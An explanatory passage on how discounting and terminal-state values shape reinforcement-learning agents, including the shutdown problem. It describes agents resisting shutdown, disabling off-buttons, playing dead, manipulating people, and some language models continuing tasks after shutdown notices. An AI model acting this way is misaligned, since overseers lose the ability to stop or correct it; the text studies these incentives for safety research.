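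### Impatience or competition?

When several agents share an environment, it may collapse because they are impatient, because each relies on the others to hold back, or both. One way to separate these causes is to work out what a single agent with the same γ would do if it had the environment to itself.

*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020) extends the tipping-point model to several actors, such as countries deciding whether to cut emissions. *Dynamic Interactions* (Barfuss) works through the two-actor version. In each year that the environment is prosperous, either actor can contribute 5 units to a common fund, which grows by a fifth and is then split equally. If both contribute, each gains 1 unit. If only one does, that actor loses 2 and the other gains 3. Each actor that does not contribute adds one percentage point to the yearly probability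 of collapse. After a collapse, both receive m a year, usually a loss, and the chance of recovery is 1 in 10,000 a year.

Barfuss compares always contributing with never contributing. The game is a tragedy if each actor does better by never contributing, whatever the other does, and a comedy if the same is true of always contributing. Between these cases, the game is a coordination problem, in which each actor does best by copying the other. The table applies the formulas in *Dynamic Interactions* to four discount factors.

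| Discount factor γ | Tragedy if m is above | Coordination problem if m is between | Comedy if m is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | -8.9 | -13.7 and -8.9 | -13.7 |
| 0.98 | -3.0 | -7.9 and -3.0 | -7.9 |
| 0.99 | -1.0 | -5.9 and -1.0 | -5.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.8 | -4.2 and 0.8 | -4.2 |

If each actor loses 5 units a year after a collapse, the game is a tragedy at γ = 0.95, a coordination problem at 0.99 and a comedy at 0.999, meaning that contributing is then best whatever the other actor does. This requires no treaty, reputation or memory of one another's conduct. If each actor loses only 3 units a year, no value of γ makes the game a comedy.

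Competition is necessary for the actors at γ = 0.95 to ruin their environment, because a single owner of both would contribute for both at any γ, even zero. Doing so yields 2 units in total this year, and any other choice yields less. When collapse means a loss of 5 units a year, impatience is necessary too, since the actors at γ = 0.999 avoid collapse without a common owner. In the model with one agent, by contrast, impatience alone is enough, and in Sorger's fishery competition alone can be enough. The fishery presumably differs because a fisherman who leaves a fish in the sea expects someone else to catch it, whereas an actor that contributes lowers the risk of collapse whatever the others do.

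If the environment survives when γ is raised, this therefore shows that patience can prevent the collapse, but not that a single agent with the lower γ would have caused it. Testing that requires a second experiment with only one agent in control.

According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), the more actors there are, the worse a collapse has to be before they cooperate. With many actors, the critical impact per actor approaches a fixed value that does not depend on how productive the common fund is.

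Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, come closer to isolating the effect of γ in agents that learn. They derive the discount factors at which cooperation is stable among agents trained by Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state, and check their predictions in simulations. In one game, two agents each decide whether to pay a cost c to give the other a benefit. The benefit is b in a productive environment and a smaller amount, d, in a degraded one. The environment is productive on the next step if both agents pay, and degraded otherwise.

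An agent that refuses once saves c now. On the next step the environment is degraded, so it receives d instead of b, and if both agents then pay, the environment recovers. Refusing is therefore not worthwhile if

γ > c/(b - d).

If helping has a cost of 1 and degradation lowers the benefit from 3 to 1.5, γ has to exceed two thirds. If degradation lowers the benefit by less than the cost of helping, no γ below 1 is high enough. Here too, a single owner of both agents would preserve the environment at any γ, because both benefits exceed the cost of helping.

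For larger groups, Geng and colleagues consider a common fund that multiplies contributions by s in a prosperous environment and by a smaller factor, s', in a degraded one. The chance of degradation equals the fraction of members who do not contribute. Cooperation in both states is stable if the number of members is less than

s + γ(s - s'),

provided that γ(s - s') is at least 1. If the multipliers are 4 and 2, a group of five can sustain cooperation when γ is above 0.5, but a group of six cannot do so at any γ below 1.

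Under these conditions, learners that already cooperate will continue to do so, but learners that don't cooperate won't necessarily start. Never cooperating can also be stable, because neither agent gains by being the only one to cooperate. In simulations of the two-player game, learners that started in this state did learn to cooperate. Geng and colleagues attribute this to chance variation in the limited experience that the agents learn from. Averaging over more experience before each update reduces this variation, so agents that learn from larger batches can take longer to stop degrading their environment, even when their γ is well above the threshold.

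## When does an agent prefer to end its own run?

An agent can end its run by finishing a task, switching itself off or ruining its environment. Whether it prefers to do so depends at least as much on the value of ending as on how heavily it discounts. Most reinforcement learning code gives a terminal state a value of zero. If all rewards are positive, continuing is worth more than zero at any discount factor γ, so the agent keeps going unless ending earns a reward. If all rewards are negative and ending carries no penalty, the agent stops as soon as it can, again whatever the value of γ.

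Programmers set the value of ending a run to zero because they have no information about what comes afterward, according to *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023). This makes ending look too bad when all rewards are positive and too good when they are all negative. The paper's remedy is to set the value deliberately low, whatever the rewards. That suits a robot whose runs end when it falls over, but not one that people may need to switch off.

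### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding a positive constant k to every reward favours longer runs, as in Koopmans's doomsday problem. A run that ends after n steps gains k(1-γⁿ)/(1-γ), which increases with n. In an endless process, every policy gains the same k/(1-γ), so their ranking doesn't change. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that loses 1 unit per step until it reaches a goal, so its best policy is to take the shortest route. Adding 1 to every reward makes them all zero, and wandering forever is then as good as reaching the goal.

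The zero point also determines whether impatience hastens or delays the end of a run. Suppose an agent loses 1 unit at every step while it runs, and can stop for good by taking a one-off penalty of 20. The discounted loss from running forever is 1/(1-γ), which exceeds 20 only if γ is above 0.95. An agent with γ = 0.9 values that loss at only 10, so it never stops. In the example with the prize of 50 units, a low γ made the agent end the process at once, but here it keeps the agent running because the penalty for stopping is immediate and the losses avoided are spread over later steps.

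The table shows what happens to this agent when a designer adds a constant to every reward, including the one for the stopping step.

| Constant added | Reward per step of running | Reward for stopping | Agent stops if γ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | -2 | -21 | 0.905 |
| 0 | -1 | -20 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | -0.5 | -19.5 | 0.974 |
| 1 | 0 | -19 | never stops |
| 2 | 1 | -18 | never stops |

To leave behaviour unchanged, the designer would also have to add a reward of k for every step after the end, or raise the last reward by the equivalent lump sum, k/(1-γ). This follows from a general rule about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. The standard method gives each state a number called its potential, and adds to each reward γ times the potential of the next state minus that of the current one. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic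 Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that, in tasks that end, this leaves behaviour unchanged only if the term left over at the end does not depend on the agent's actions. Setting the potential to zero at every terminal state meets this condition. Adding k to every reward is equivalent to giving all states, including terminal ones, a potential of -k/(1-γ), so the leftover term depends on when the agent ends the run.

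### Death in universal artificial intelligence

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly. The probabilities it assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. If the probabilities add up to 0.9, there is a 10 per cent chance that no observation comes. The agent would then never act again, because it chooses each action in response to its latest observation.

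They prove that this kind of death is equivalent to entering a terminal state, so the agent behaves as if death were worth zero, although nobody programmed that value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If rewards are all negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting rewards from between 0 and 1 to between -1 and 0 is enough to reverse its behaviour.

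The proofs use only the signs of the rewards, so these results hold for both patient and impatient agents. But they cover only immediate and certain death. An agent with positive rewards may accept a risk of death in return for a higher reward, especially if it is impatient. An impatient agent with negative rewards may delay death if reaching it is unpleasant, as in the stopping-cost example.

AIXI has to learn about its environment. Each time it survives a risky step, it becomes more confident that the environment is safe, because the only evidence to the contrary would be its own death. Suppose an agent starts out thinking it equally likely that its environment is safe or that it kills the agent with a probability of 1 per cent per step. After surviving 500 steps, the agent gives the dangerous environment a probability of 0.7 per cent, even if that is the one it is in. Martin and colleagues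 prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, on the course of action it actually takes, falls to zero. Since a risk of death works like extra discounting, such an agent should become more patient as it gets older. It can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety measure. An agent that wants to die would destroy itself as soon as it could, before it became dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also pose risks. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) call such an agent fairly safe but not very useful, because it would shut down instead of working.

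Gunter and colleagues also prove that a near-optimal agent that shuts down in testing will still shut down in a slightly different environment, and almost as quickly, unless it can "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. For example, if the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step it runs and zero for shutting down, a sleep mode with a reward of 0.001 per step is enough to make it choose sleep instead. They say that a high discount rate might encourage shutdown, but in the stopping-cost example it discourages shutdown.

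### Imitators that never finish

The same problem arises in imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. In a common method, a neural network called a discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the agent. Two popular formulas for calculating the agent's reward from D are -log(1-D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative. The task usually ends when the agent succeeds, and the code then gives it zero reward.

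Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show how the positive formula goes wrong in a task with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Suppose the imitator goes back to the first state once before finishing. The move from the first state to the second makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the imitator's, so D is 1/2. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the imitator's, so D is 2/3. The expert never goes back, so that move earns almost nothing. The detour still pays if

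log 2 > log 3 × (1-γ²)/γ,

which holds when γ is above 0.73. At those rewards a second detour pays too, and so does every later one, so a patient imitator never reaches the goal.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, find a similar threshold for a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of 1 for each expert action and 0 for any other. On the last step, finishing yields a reward of 1 and ends the run. Alternating between wrong and right actions instead yields γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …, which is at least 1 once γ reaches 0.618. They call this incentive to prolong the run survival bias. Designers usually set γ close to 1, which worsens the problem by making the agent patient.

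Negative rewards cause the opposite fault, termination bias, in which the agent ends the run as fast as it can. This helps when completing the task is the only way to end the run, but not when the agent can also end it by stepping into lava or opening the wrong door. Either bias can make an imitator look better than it is. In Jena and colleagues' simpler tasks, agents with negative rewards reached the goal even when the discriminator had learned nothing and always gave D = 1/2. In a similar test by Kostrikov and colleagues, a simulated hopping robot given positive rewards reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations.

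They fix this by letting the discriminator also learn a reward for the terminal state, so that the value of ending is inferred from the demonstrations. With positive rewards, a simulated robot arm failed to learn its task from 600 human demonstrations without this correction, but learned quickly with it. Jena and colleagues object that one learned value cannot distinguish success from failure when a run can end in several ways. A reward of r per step in the terminal state is worth r/(1-γ), so a patient agent may care more about reaching any ending than about reaching the right one.

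They propose the reward log D - log(1-D), which can be positive or negative, and prove that looping never beats finishing under a perfect discriminator. But Kostrikov and colleagues had already examined this formula, and the proof doesn't cover a problem that arises early in training. At that stage, the discriminator easily tells the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the run early.

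Later methods still need special handling of endings. *LS-IQ* (2023) replaces the assumed value of zero for an ending with a learned value, and *RAPID* (2025) builds on it for fast-flying drones, whose runs end at a goal or in a collision. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) shifts its robots' learned rewards until all are negative, so that the robots complete the task. The termination bias is harmless there because the robots' runs end early only on success.

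Agents can learn to avoid endings in other settings. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A learned reward function gave the agent reward for reaching the top of a ladder on the way to a key. Completing the level would have ended the game, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study robots that a human supervisor can halt with an emergency stop. If the code treats the stop as a terminal state, the robot learns to avoid it even when all rewards are zero, presumably because the algorithm also adds a small bonus for varied behaviour at every step, which the robot loses when it stops. They fix this the way Pardo and colleagues handle time limits, by valuing the last state as if the run had continued.

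### An AI that wants to shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down, and putting obstacles between it and that goal. For instance, people could lock the off-button in a safe and offer the AI access in return for useful work. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off instead of using the skill against anyone.

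They argue that shutdown is easier to specify as a goal than human flourishing, and that the AI's attempts to reach it would reveal dangerous abilities. A shutdown goal also leaves less room for endless precautions. An AI that wants to make a thousand paperclips may keep gathering resources to make sure it has succeeded, whereas an AI that has shut down can't do anything more.

Nate Soares and colleagues objected in 2015 that an AI that prefers to be shut down would manipulate people into switching it off. It might behave so badly that they had no choice, or manipulate them so easily that it never did any work. Impatience makes provocation more attractive. Suppose that honest work leads to shutdown after a fixed number of steps, while provoking people has a 1 per cent chance of success at each step and so takes 100 steps on average. An AI with a discount factor of γ = 0.999 chooses honest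 work over provocation if the task takes up to 95 steps. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 69 steps, and at γ = 0.9 it is 23. Discounting favours provocation because the gain from a very early shutdown outweighs the loss from an equally likely very late one.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that people could respond to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, cutting the AI's computing power until it can barely act but waiting before they end the run. In this example, a delay of 500 steps raises the longest task the AI will do by 500 steps, whatever γ is. To get 1,000 steps of work, people would need a delay of about 977 steps at γ = 0.9 and 905 at γ = 0.999, so the AI's impatience makes little difference for long tasks. The reply assumes that the AI believes the threat and doesn't already count very low computing power as shutdown.

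Some kinds of manipulation are more attractive to patient agents. Elliott Thornley finds in *The Shutdown Problem* that more patient agents will give up more to influence whether someone presses their off-button. A shutdown-seeking AI might also try to disempower people first so that they couldn't interrupt its attempt. Goldstein and Robinson answer that this would be riskier than just trying to shut down. A very patient AI might still prepare for longer. If preparation raised its chance of success from 99 to 99.9 per cent, it would spend up to 90 steps on it at γ = 0.9999, but none at γ = 0.99.

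The AI could also learn the wrong goal. If training rewards it for pressing the button, it may disable the button so that it can keep pressing it. At γ = 0.99 it would spend up to 458 steps disabling the button in order to press it at every step afterwards, but at γ = 0.9 it would spend at most 21. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that negative rewards, as in Martin and colleagues' model, might avoid this problem. Negative rewards would require a patient AI, however, because an impatient one may put off shutting down if doing so takes effort.

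A shutdown-seeking AI might also build helpers that do not want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to make them shutdown-seeking too, since it would face the same dangers from a badly designed helper as people do. But the AI needs its helpers to behave only until it shuts down, and the more impatient it is, the less time it will spend checking them. The AI might count its copies as part of itself and try to destroy them all. Impatience could discourage a long campaign against them, but it could also lead the AI to choose the quickest method over a safer one.

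An AI that seeks shutdown may do too little useful work, even if it harms nobody. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that technical solutions generally reduce performance a great deal. Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only to test the development process and then deploying AIs with other goals. They concede that the deployed AIs would no longer switch themselves off if they acquired a dangerous ability.

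## Are impatient agents easier to shut down?

An agent that earns reward only while it runs has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and the more it values later rewards, the stronger the reason. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit per step, with a 1 per cent chance at each step that someone shuts it down for good. Its future is worth 1/(1-0.99γ) with this risk, which works like extra discounting, and 1/(1-γ) without it. The agent would therefore pay up to

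1/(1-γ) - 1/(1-0.99γ)

to remove the risk. This is about 0.8 units at γ = 0.9, 50 at γ = 0.99 and 909 at γ = 0.999. As a share of what its future would be worth without the risk, the price rises from 8 to 50 to 91 per cent.

Resisting shutdown usually takes time. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step and knows when people will shut it down, and disabling the off-button takes k steps in which it earns nothing. If it resists, it does best to keep working until the last k steps before shutdown and then disable the button. It gives up (1-γᵏ)/(1-γ) in those steps and gains later rewards worth γᵏ/(1-γ). Resisting is therefore better for the agent if γᵏ is more than a half, which allows up to 6 steps at γ = 0.9, 68 at 0.99 and 692 at 0.999. Even an agent with γ = 0.9 resists if it can do so quickly. Every agent in this example leaves the button alone until the last k steps, so a test that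 ended earlier could not reveal which agents would resist.

The same condition applies to useful work. If an agent can spend k steps building a tool that doubles its reward from then on, it will do so only if γᵏ is more than a half. An agent with γ = 0.99 will spend up to 68 steps on either the tool or the button. Lowering γ to 0.9 reduces both limits to 6 steps.

### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley finds a similar trade-off from weaker assumptions. *The Shutdown Problem* proves three theorems about agents that can influence whether someone presses their off-button. The first shows that an agent that loses nothing by interfering, and isn't averse to it, will try to prevent the press if it prefers the button unpressed and will try to cause the press if it prefers the button pressed.

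The second theorem shows that agents will usually have a preference about the button. It assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, independent of which other options are available, and complete. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, so that the slightest improvement to either would make the agent prefer it. Suppose an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in a short run or in a long run, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of these pairs, and in at least 30 it has a preference that could lead it to interfere with the button.

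Patience comes in with the third theorem, which allows interference to be costly. It keeps the assumptions of the second and adds that the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when the shutdown happens. In the simplest case, there are four plans:

- Carry on: achieve i now and j later.
- Invest: achieve i - e now and j + ke later.
- Borrow: achieve i + e now and j - le later.
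- Shut down: achieve i now, after which someone presses the button.

Thornley calls an agent patient in such a case if it prefers investing to carrying on, and carrying on to borrowing. The numbers k and l are the sizes of the later gain and loss for each unit given up or gained now. If the agent discounts at a constant γ and the gain or loss comes n steps later, it is patient only if both k and l exceed 1/γⁿ. Over ten steps, this threshold is about 2.9 at γ = 0.9 and 1.1 at γ = 0.99.

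The proof has three cases, because completeness guarantees that the agent prefers carrying on to shutting down, prefers shutting down to carrying on, or is indifferent. If it prefers to carry on, then by transitivity it also prefers investing to shutting down, so it will give up e now for a future in which the button stays unpressed. If it prefers to shut down, it also prefers shutting down to borrowing, so it will forgo an extra e now to have the button pressed. If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow.

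The theorem does not establish whether the agent prefers to keep running or to stop. A more patient agent will give up more to prevent shutdown if it wants to keep running, and more to cause shutdown if it wants to stop. The theorem also does not show that the agent would give up e now merely to keep j, because the agent that gives up e gets j + ke later, which is more than it would have had by carrying on.

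In Thornley's example, an agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. It assigns no value to shutting down without having found any facts, so it also prefers finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first and then shutting down. It will therefore give up 50 facts to prevent the shutdown. This takes very little patience, since a constant discount factor γ only has to exceed 0.495, an effective horizon of about two steps. At γ = 0.1 the agent would still give up to 10 facts, and at γ = 0.99 it would give up as many as 99.

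Thornley considers impatience a promising remedy, but points out that any degree of it makes the agent either less useful or less safe. It works only if people can ensure that interfering with the shutdown button requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to. Another remedy is to train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be sure this dislike was general enough, because an agent can interfere in many ways, such as misleading people, making threats, building a decoy button or creating copies that ignore the real one. A patient agent will also devote more resources to finding a method that its training did not cover.

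### Do most goals favour staying on?

Another group of theorems uses counts of goals to establish which actions agents tend to favour. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) consider every way of reassigning a reward function's rewards among the states, and compare how many of the resulting functions favour each action. In their model, an agent that is shut down enters a state it can't leave, but it keeps receiving that state's reward forever, unlike in the terminal states discussed so far.

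Some of their results hold for every γ, but only if the options that follow one action include an exact copy of those that follow the other. For example, suppose an agent can shut down or step straight into one of three rooms and stay there. Each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent prefers a room to shutdown in three quarters of the reassignments, however patient it is.

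Few environments are so symmetrical. For shutdown in general, Turner and colleagues therefore assume that the agent maximises its long-run average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. Then only the states where the agent ends up matter, and an agent that hasn't been shut down can usually choose from more of them. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

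A small example shows what happens below γ = 1. Put the three rooms at the end of a corridor with m states, and let every state's reward be a random number between 0 and 1. The chance that the agent does better by staying on is then

1/2 + γᵐ/4.

| Length of corridor | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10 steps | 59% | 73% | 75% | 75% |
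| 100 steps | 50% | 59% | 73% | 75% |

If the rooms are far away, an impatient agent is about equally likely to stay on or shut down. Impatience weakens the tendency to stay on, but in this example it never makes shutdown the more likely choice.

Discounting can make shutdown the better choice under some rewards. Suppose an agent that stays on must pass through a ten-step corridor, and every state gives a reward of 1 except for one that gives 0. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, shutting down is better if the 0 is in any of the ten corridor states and worse only if it is in the shutdown state, so the general result about shutdown does not extend to discounting agents. Turner and colleagues prove that their measure of power, an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals, changes smoothly with γ. An action that strictly increases power at γ = 1 therefore also increases it when γ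 is close enough to 1. They only conjecture that agents with such a γ will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the counting argument to agents that don't act optimally. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies it to goals that an agent might have learned in training. Krakovna and Kramar imagine an agent in a new situation where it can shut down or go on to states it never met in training. Its training doesn't determine the rewards of those states, so they assume the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training.

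The proof works by swapping the rewards for shutting down and staying on. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 5 for shutting down and 2 per step for staying in a neighbouring room. If shutdown is assumed to be rewarded only once, then at γ = 0.5 it is worth 5 and the room is worth 4, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the rewards makes the room worth 10 and shutdown worth 2, so the agent stays on. With n such rooms, every goal that favours shutdown has n swapped versions that favour staying on, so at least n/(n+1) of the goals favour staying on.

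The swap works for any state that the agent can return to repeatedly, provided that the discounted number of visits is more than 1. This does not require a very high γ, although Krakovna and Kramar describe it as requiring a high one. A neighbouring room where the agent can stay qualifies at any γ above zero. A more distant one qualifies if it is at most 22 steps away at γ = 0.9, or 459 steps at γ = 0.99. With one such room at each of these distances, staying on is better under at least 96 per cent of goals at γ = 0.9 and 99.8 per cent at γ = 0.99, so impatience makes very little difference. These results assume that the agent is rewarded for shutdown only once. If it were rewarded at every step after shutdown, as in Turner and colleagues' model, only neighbouring rooms would qualify at any γ below 1.

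### Do the theorems predict what agents will do?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that none of these results gives much reason to expect agents to resist shutdown when carrying on would cause a catastrophe. Thorstad objects to Krakovna and Kramar's argument on the grounds that training does constrain what an agent does in new situations. A person who has learned not to steal goats will not steal an unattended albino snake just because they have never seen one. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honour requests is likely to honour an unfamiliar request to shut down. Krakovna and Kramar list the equal-likelihood assumption among the simplifications they would like later work to relax.

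In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. The theorems concern avoiding shutdown, and do not show that agents would seize power from humanity without further argument. They also seem too easy to get around. If a designer replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent could only do things like count sheep, then by the same counting most goals would favour entering Dreamland and staying there. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat Dreamland much like shutdown, then counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do.

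The third objection seems the most serious. An agent acts on the values it has, and we learn little about it by rearranging those values. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her is not lucky to have turned out that way, even though most rearrangements of their values would favour some crime.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes up Thorstad's earlier discussion of the theorems and defends part of the idea behind them. It grants that results that rest on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support, but argues that such results are more likely to predict behaviour if agents will have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power.

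Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorems leave out the request to shut down. When people ask an agent to stop, they give it evidence that carrying on could end badly, and an agent that cares about the outcome may then prefer to shut down. An agent that respects people's wishes will also mind interfering with the shutdown button after such a request, whereas the first theorem assumes that it doesn't mind. Thornley (2025) had already given four reasons, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, to doubt that agents will reliably care in this way: people may reward the wrong behaviour, the agent may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, nobody can yet check what it has learned, and it may start to work against its own training. Thorstad accepts that agents will not always do what people want, but thinks it is a much stronger claim that they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

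Impatience would make Thorstad's mechanism less reliable, because the harm that a shutdown request is meant to prevent usually lies in the future, and an impatient agent gives future harm less weight. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit per step and concludes from a request that, unless it stops now, it will cause harm worth 10,000 units in 100 steps' time. At γ = 0.99 the discounted harm is 3,660 and the value of carrying on is 100, so the agent shuts down. At γ = 0.9 the value of carrying on falls to 10, but the discounted harm falls to 0.27, so the agent keeps going.

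In experiments on language models, compliance with shutdown depends heavily on how the request is worded. Thorstad recounts that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that three leading models kept working through a list of maths problems in 88 to 95 per cent of trials after a notice that the next request for a problem would trigger their shutdown. Thorstad also reports that Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda eliminated such resistance in three models by telling them exactly how to comply. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded coding sessions and let seven models check who had sent them. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the type of task, and some wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished. None of these experiments varies a discount factor, so they don't show whether more impatient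 models would comply more often.

### When a shorter horizon makes things worse

An agent that is easy to shut down may still do damage before anyone tries. If an agent has goals that people share and a long horizon, it looks after whatever it will need later. As its horizon shrinks, it becomes more willing to use up resources for quick gains, as the earlier sections describe. This trend reverses only when the horizon is so short that most destructive plans take too long to pay off for the agent to pursue them.

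The example of an agent that can earn 1 unit per step forever, or take 50 units and end the process, can show where the turning point lies. Without any preparation, the agent takes the 50 whenever γ is below 0.98, and there is no turning point at all. Now suppose it first has to prepare for d steps, during which it earns nothing. It goes ahead if

γᵈ × 50 > 1/(1-γ).

A patient agent won't end the process to get the prize, because the endless stream of rewards is worth more to it. A very impatient agent won't either, because the prize is too far away. The incentive to end the process is strongest when the agent's effective horizon is d + 1 steps, one step longer than the preparation. The table shows which agents end the process.

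| Steps of preparation | Ends the process for 50 units if γ is | Ends it for 500 units if γ is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.98 | below 0.998 |
| 2 | between 0.15 and 0.979 | between 0.05 and 0.998 |
| 10 | between 0.79 and 0.974 | between 0.59 and 0.998 |
| 18 | never | between 0.77 and 0.998 |

The lower end of each range is the turning point, which depends on how long the damage takes to arrange and how much the agent gains from it. With ten steps of preparation and a prize of 50, an agent is safely short-sighted if γ is below 0.79, an effective horizon of about five steps. If a more capable agent can prepare in two steps, γ has to be below 0.15, or below 0.05 if the agent can also find a prize of 500. Near-absolute power would presumably be a far larger prize. No discount factor above zero is therefore safe for agents of every ability, and a designer who doesn't know how quickly an agent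 could do harm can't tell whether its γ is above or below the turning point.

Making a patient agent moderately impatient may be the worst choice. With ten steps of preparation and a prize of 50, an agent with γ = 0.999 leaves the process running but would spend up to 692 steps disabling its off-button. An agent with γ = 0.9 would spend only up to 6 steps disabling it, but would end the process.

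A designer could set γ = 0 and still get useful work from the agent by changing the reward. People would rate each possible action by what they expect it to lead to, and the agent would pick the action with the highest rating. Pitis's proof implies that a designer can always choose rewards that make an agent with γ = 0 act as patiently as any other, so such an agent could in principle do everything a far-sighted one does. It would then be only as safe as the ratings. If they reflected people's judgement of each action, the agent would have no reason of its own to protect its future. But a system that has to predict the ratings of people who think ahead may learn to think ahead itself, so the designer would have to check that it was as short-sighted as intended.

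### Agents that do not care how long they run

The third theorem also suggests giving up completeness, which would leave the agent's patience unchanged. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. If two runs both end at step 100, for example, such an agent prefers the one with more money. It has no preference between runs that end at different steps, however good one of them is. Thornley defines having no preference as choosing at random. Together with some conditions that competent agents should meet anyway, this implies what Thornley calls neutrality, which means that the agent never gives up anything it values merely to make one length more likely than another.

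One of Thornley's examples is an agent that wants only paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip now and has a 10 per cent chance of surviving to make 2 more at the next step. If it resists, it makes none now and has a 90 per cent chance of making 2 at the next step. Before discounting, resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2, so an ordinary agent resists if its γ is above 0.625. A neutral agent compares the two options separately for short and long runs. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip instead of 0 if the run is short, and 3 instead of 2 if it is long, so the agent allows it whatever its γ.

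This requires that resisting shutdown set back the agent's goal, which Thornley expects in nearly all situations, since the agent can't spend that time making paperclips. A neutral agent might still block its off-button by accident, for example by building a factory on top of it. It might also resist if surviving a shutdown attempt would show that it was powerful enough to achieve much more later. Thornley suggests having several ways to shut an agent down and making resistance set back its goal further.

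A neutral agent can still invest. In another example, the agent can add $1 to its user's account now or $3 at the next step, with a 1 per cent chance of shutdown in between. If it gives the shorter and longer runs equal weight, taking the $1 scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. It would turn down an investment that paid $1.50, even though the user would gain on average, because equal weights exaggerate the chance of an early shutdown. The designer can correct this in training by giving the longer run more weight.

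The weights act as a discount factor. A neutral agent values later rewards as if it faced a fixed schedule of shutdown risks that it could not change. If the designer picks weights that imply γ = 0.99, the neutral agent, like an ordinary agent with the same γ, will spend up to 68 steps building the tool that doubles its reward. Unlike the ordinary agent, it will not spend even one step disabling the button.

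Thornley and colleagues train this behaviour with a method called DReST, short for discounted reward for same-length trajectories. Here "discounted" means that the agent gets less reward each time it repeats a length it has already chosen, not that later rewards count for less. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it can only vary the length by choosing at random. Thornley reports that the method worked well in a 2025 test on simple reinforcement learning agents. Thorstad reports that in 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on small grids where pressing a button made the run longer. The agents learned to choose between the lengths almost evenly, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for whichever length they chose.

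Thorstad objects that this measure misses a large loss of performance. If the short run offers 1 coin and the long run 99, an agent that picks each run half the time gets a perfect score but collects only 50 coins on average, while an ordinary agent collects 99. Thorstad compares the first agent's reasoning to that of someone who decides not to pay their taxes because, whether or not they go to prison, they will be better off not having paid. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

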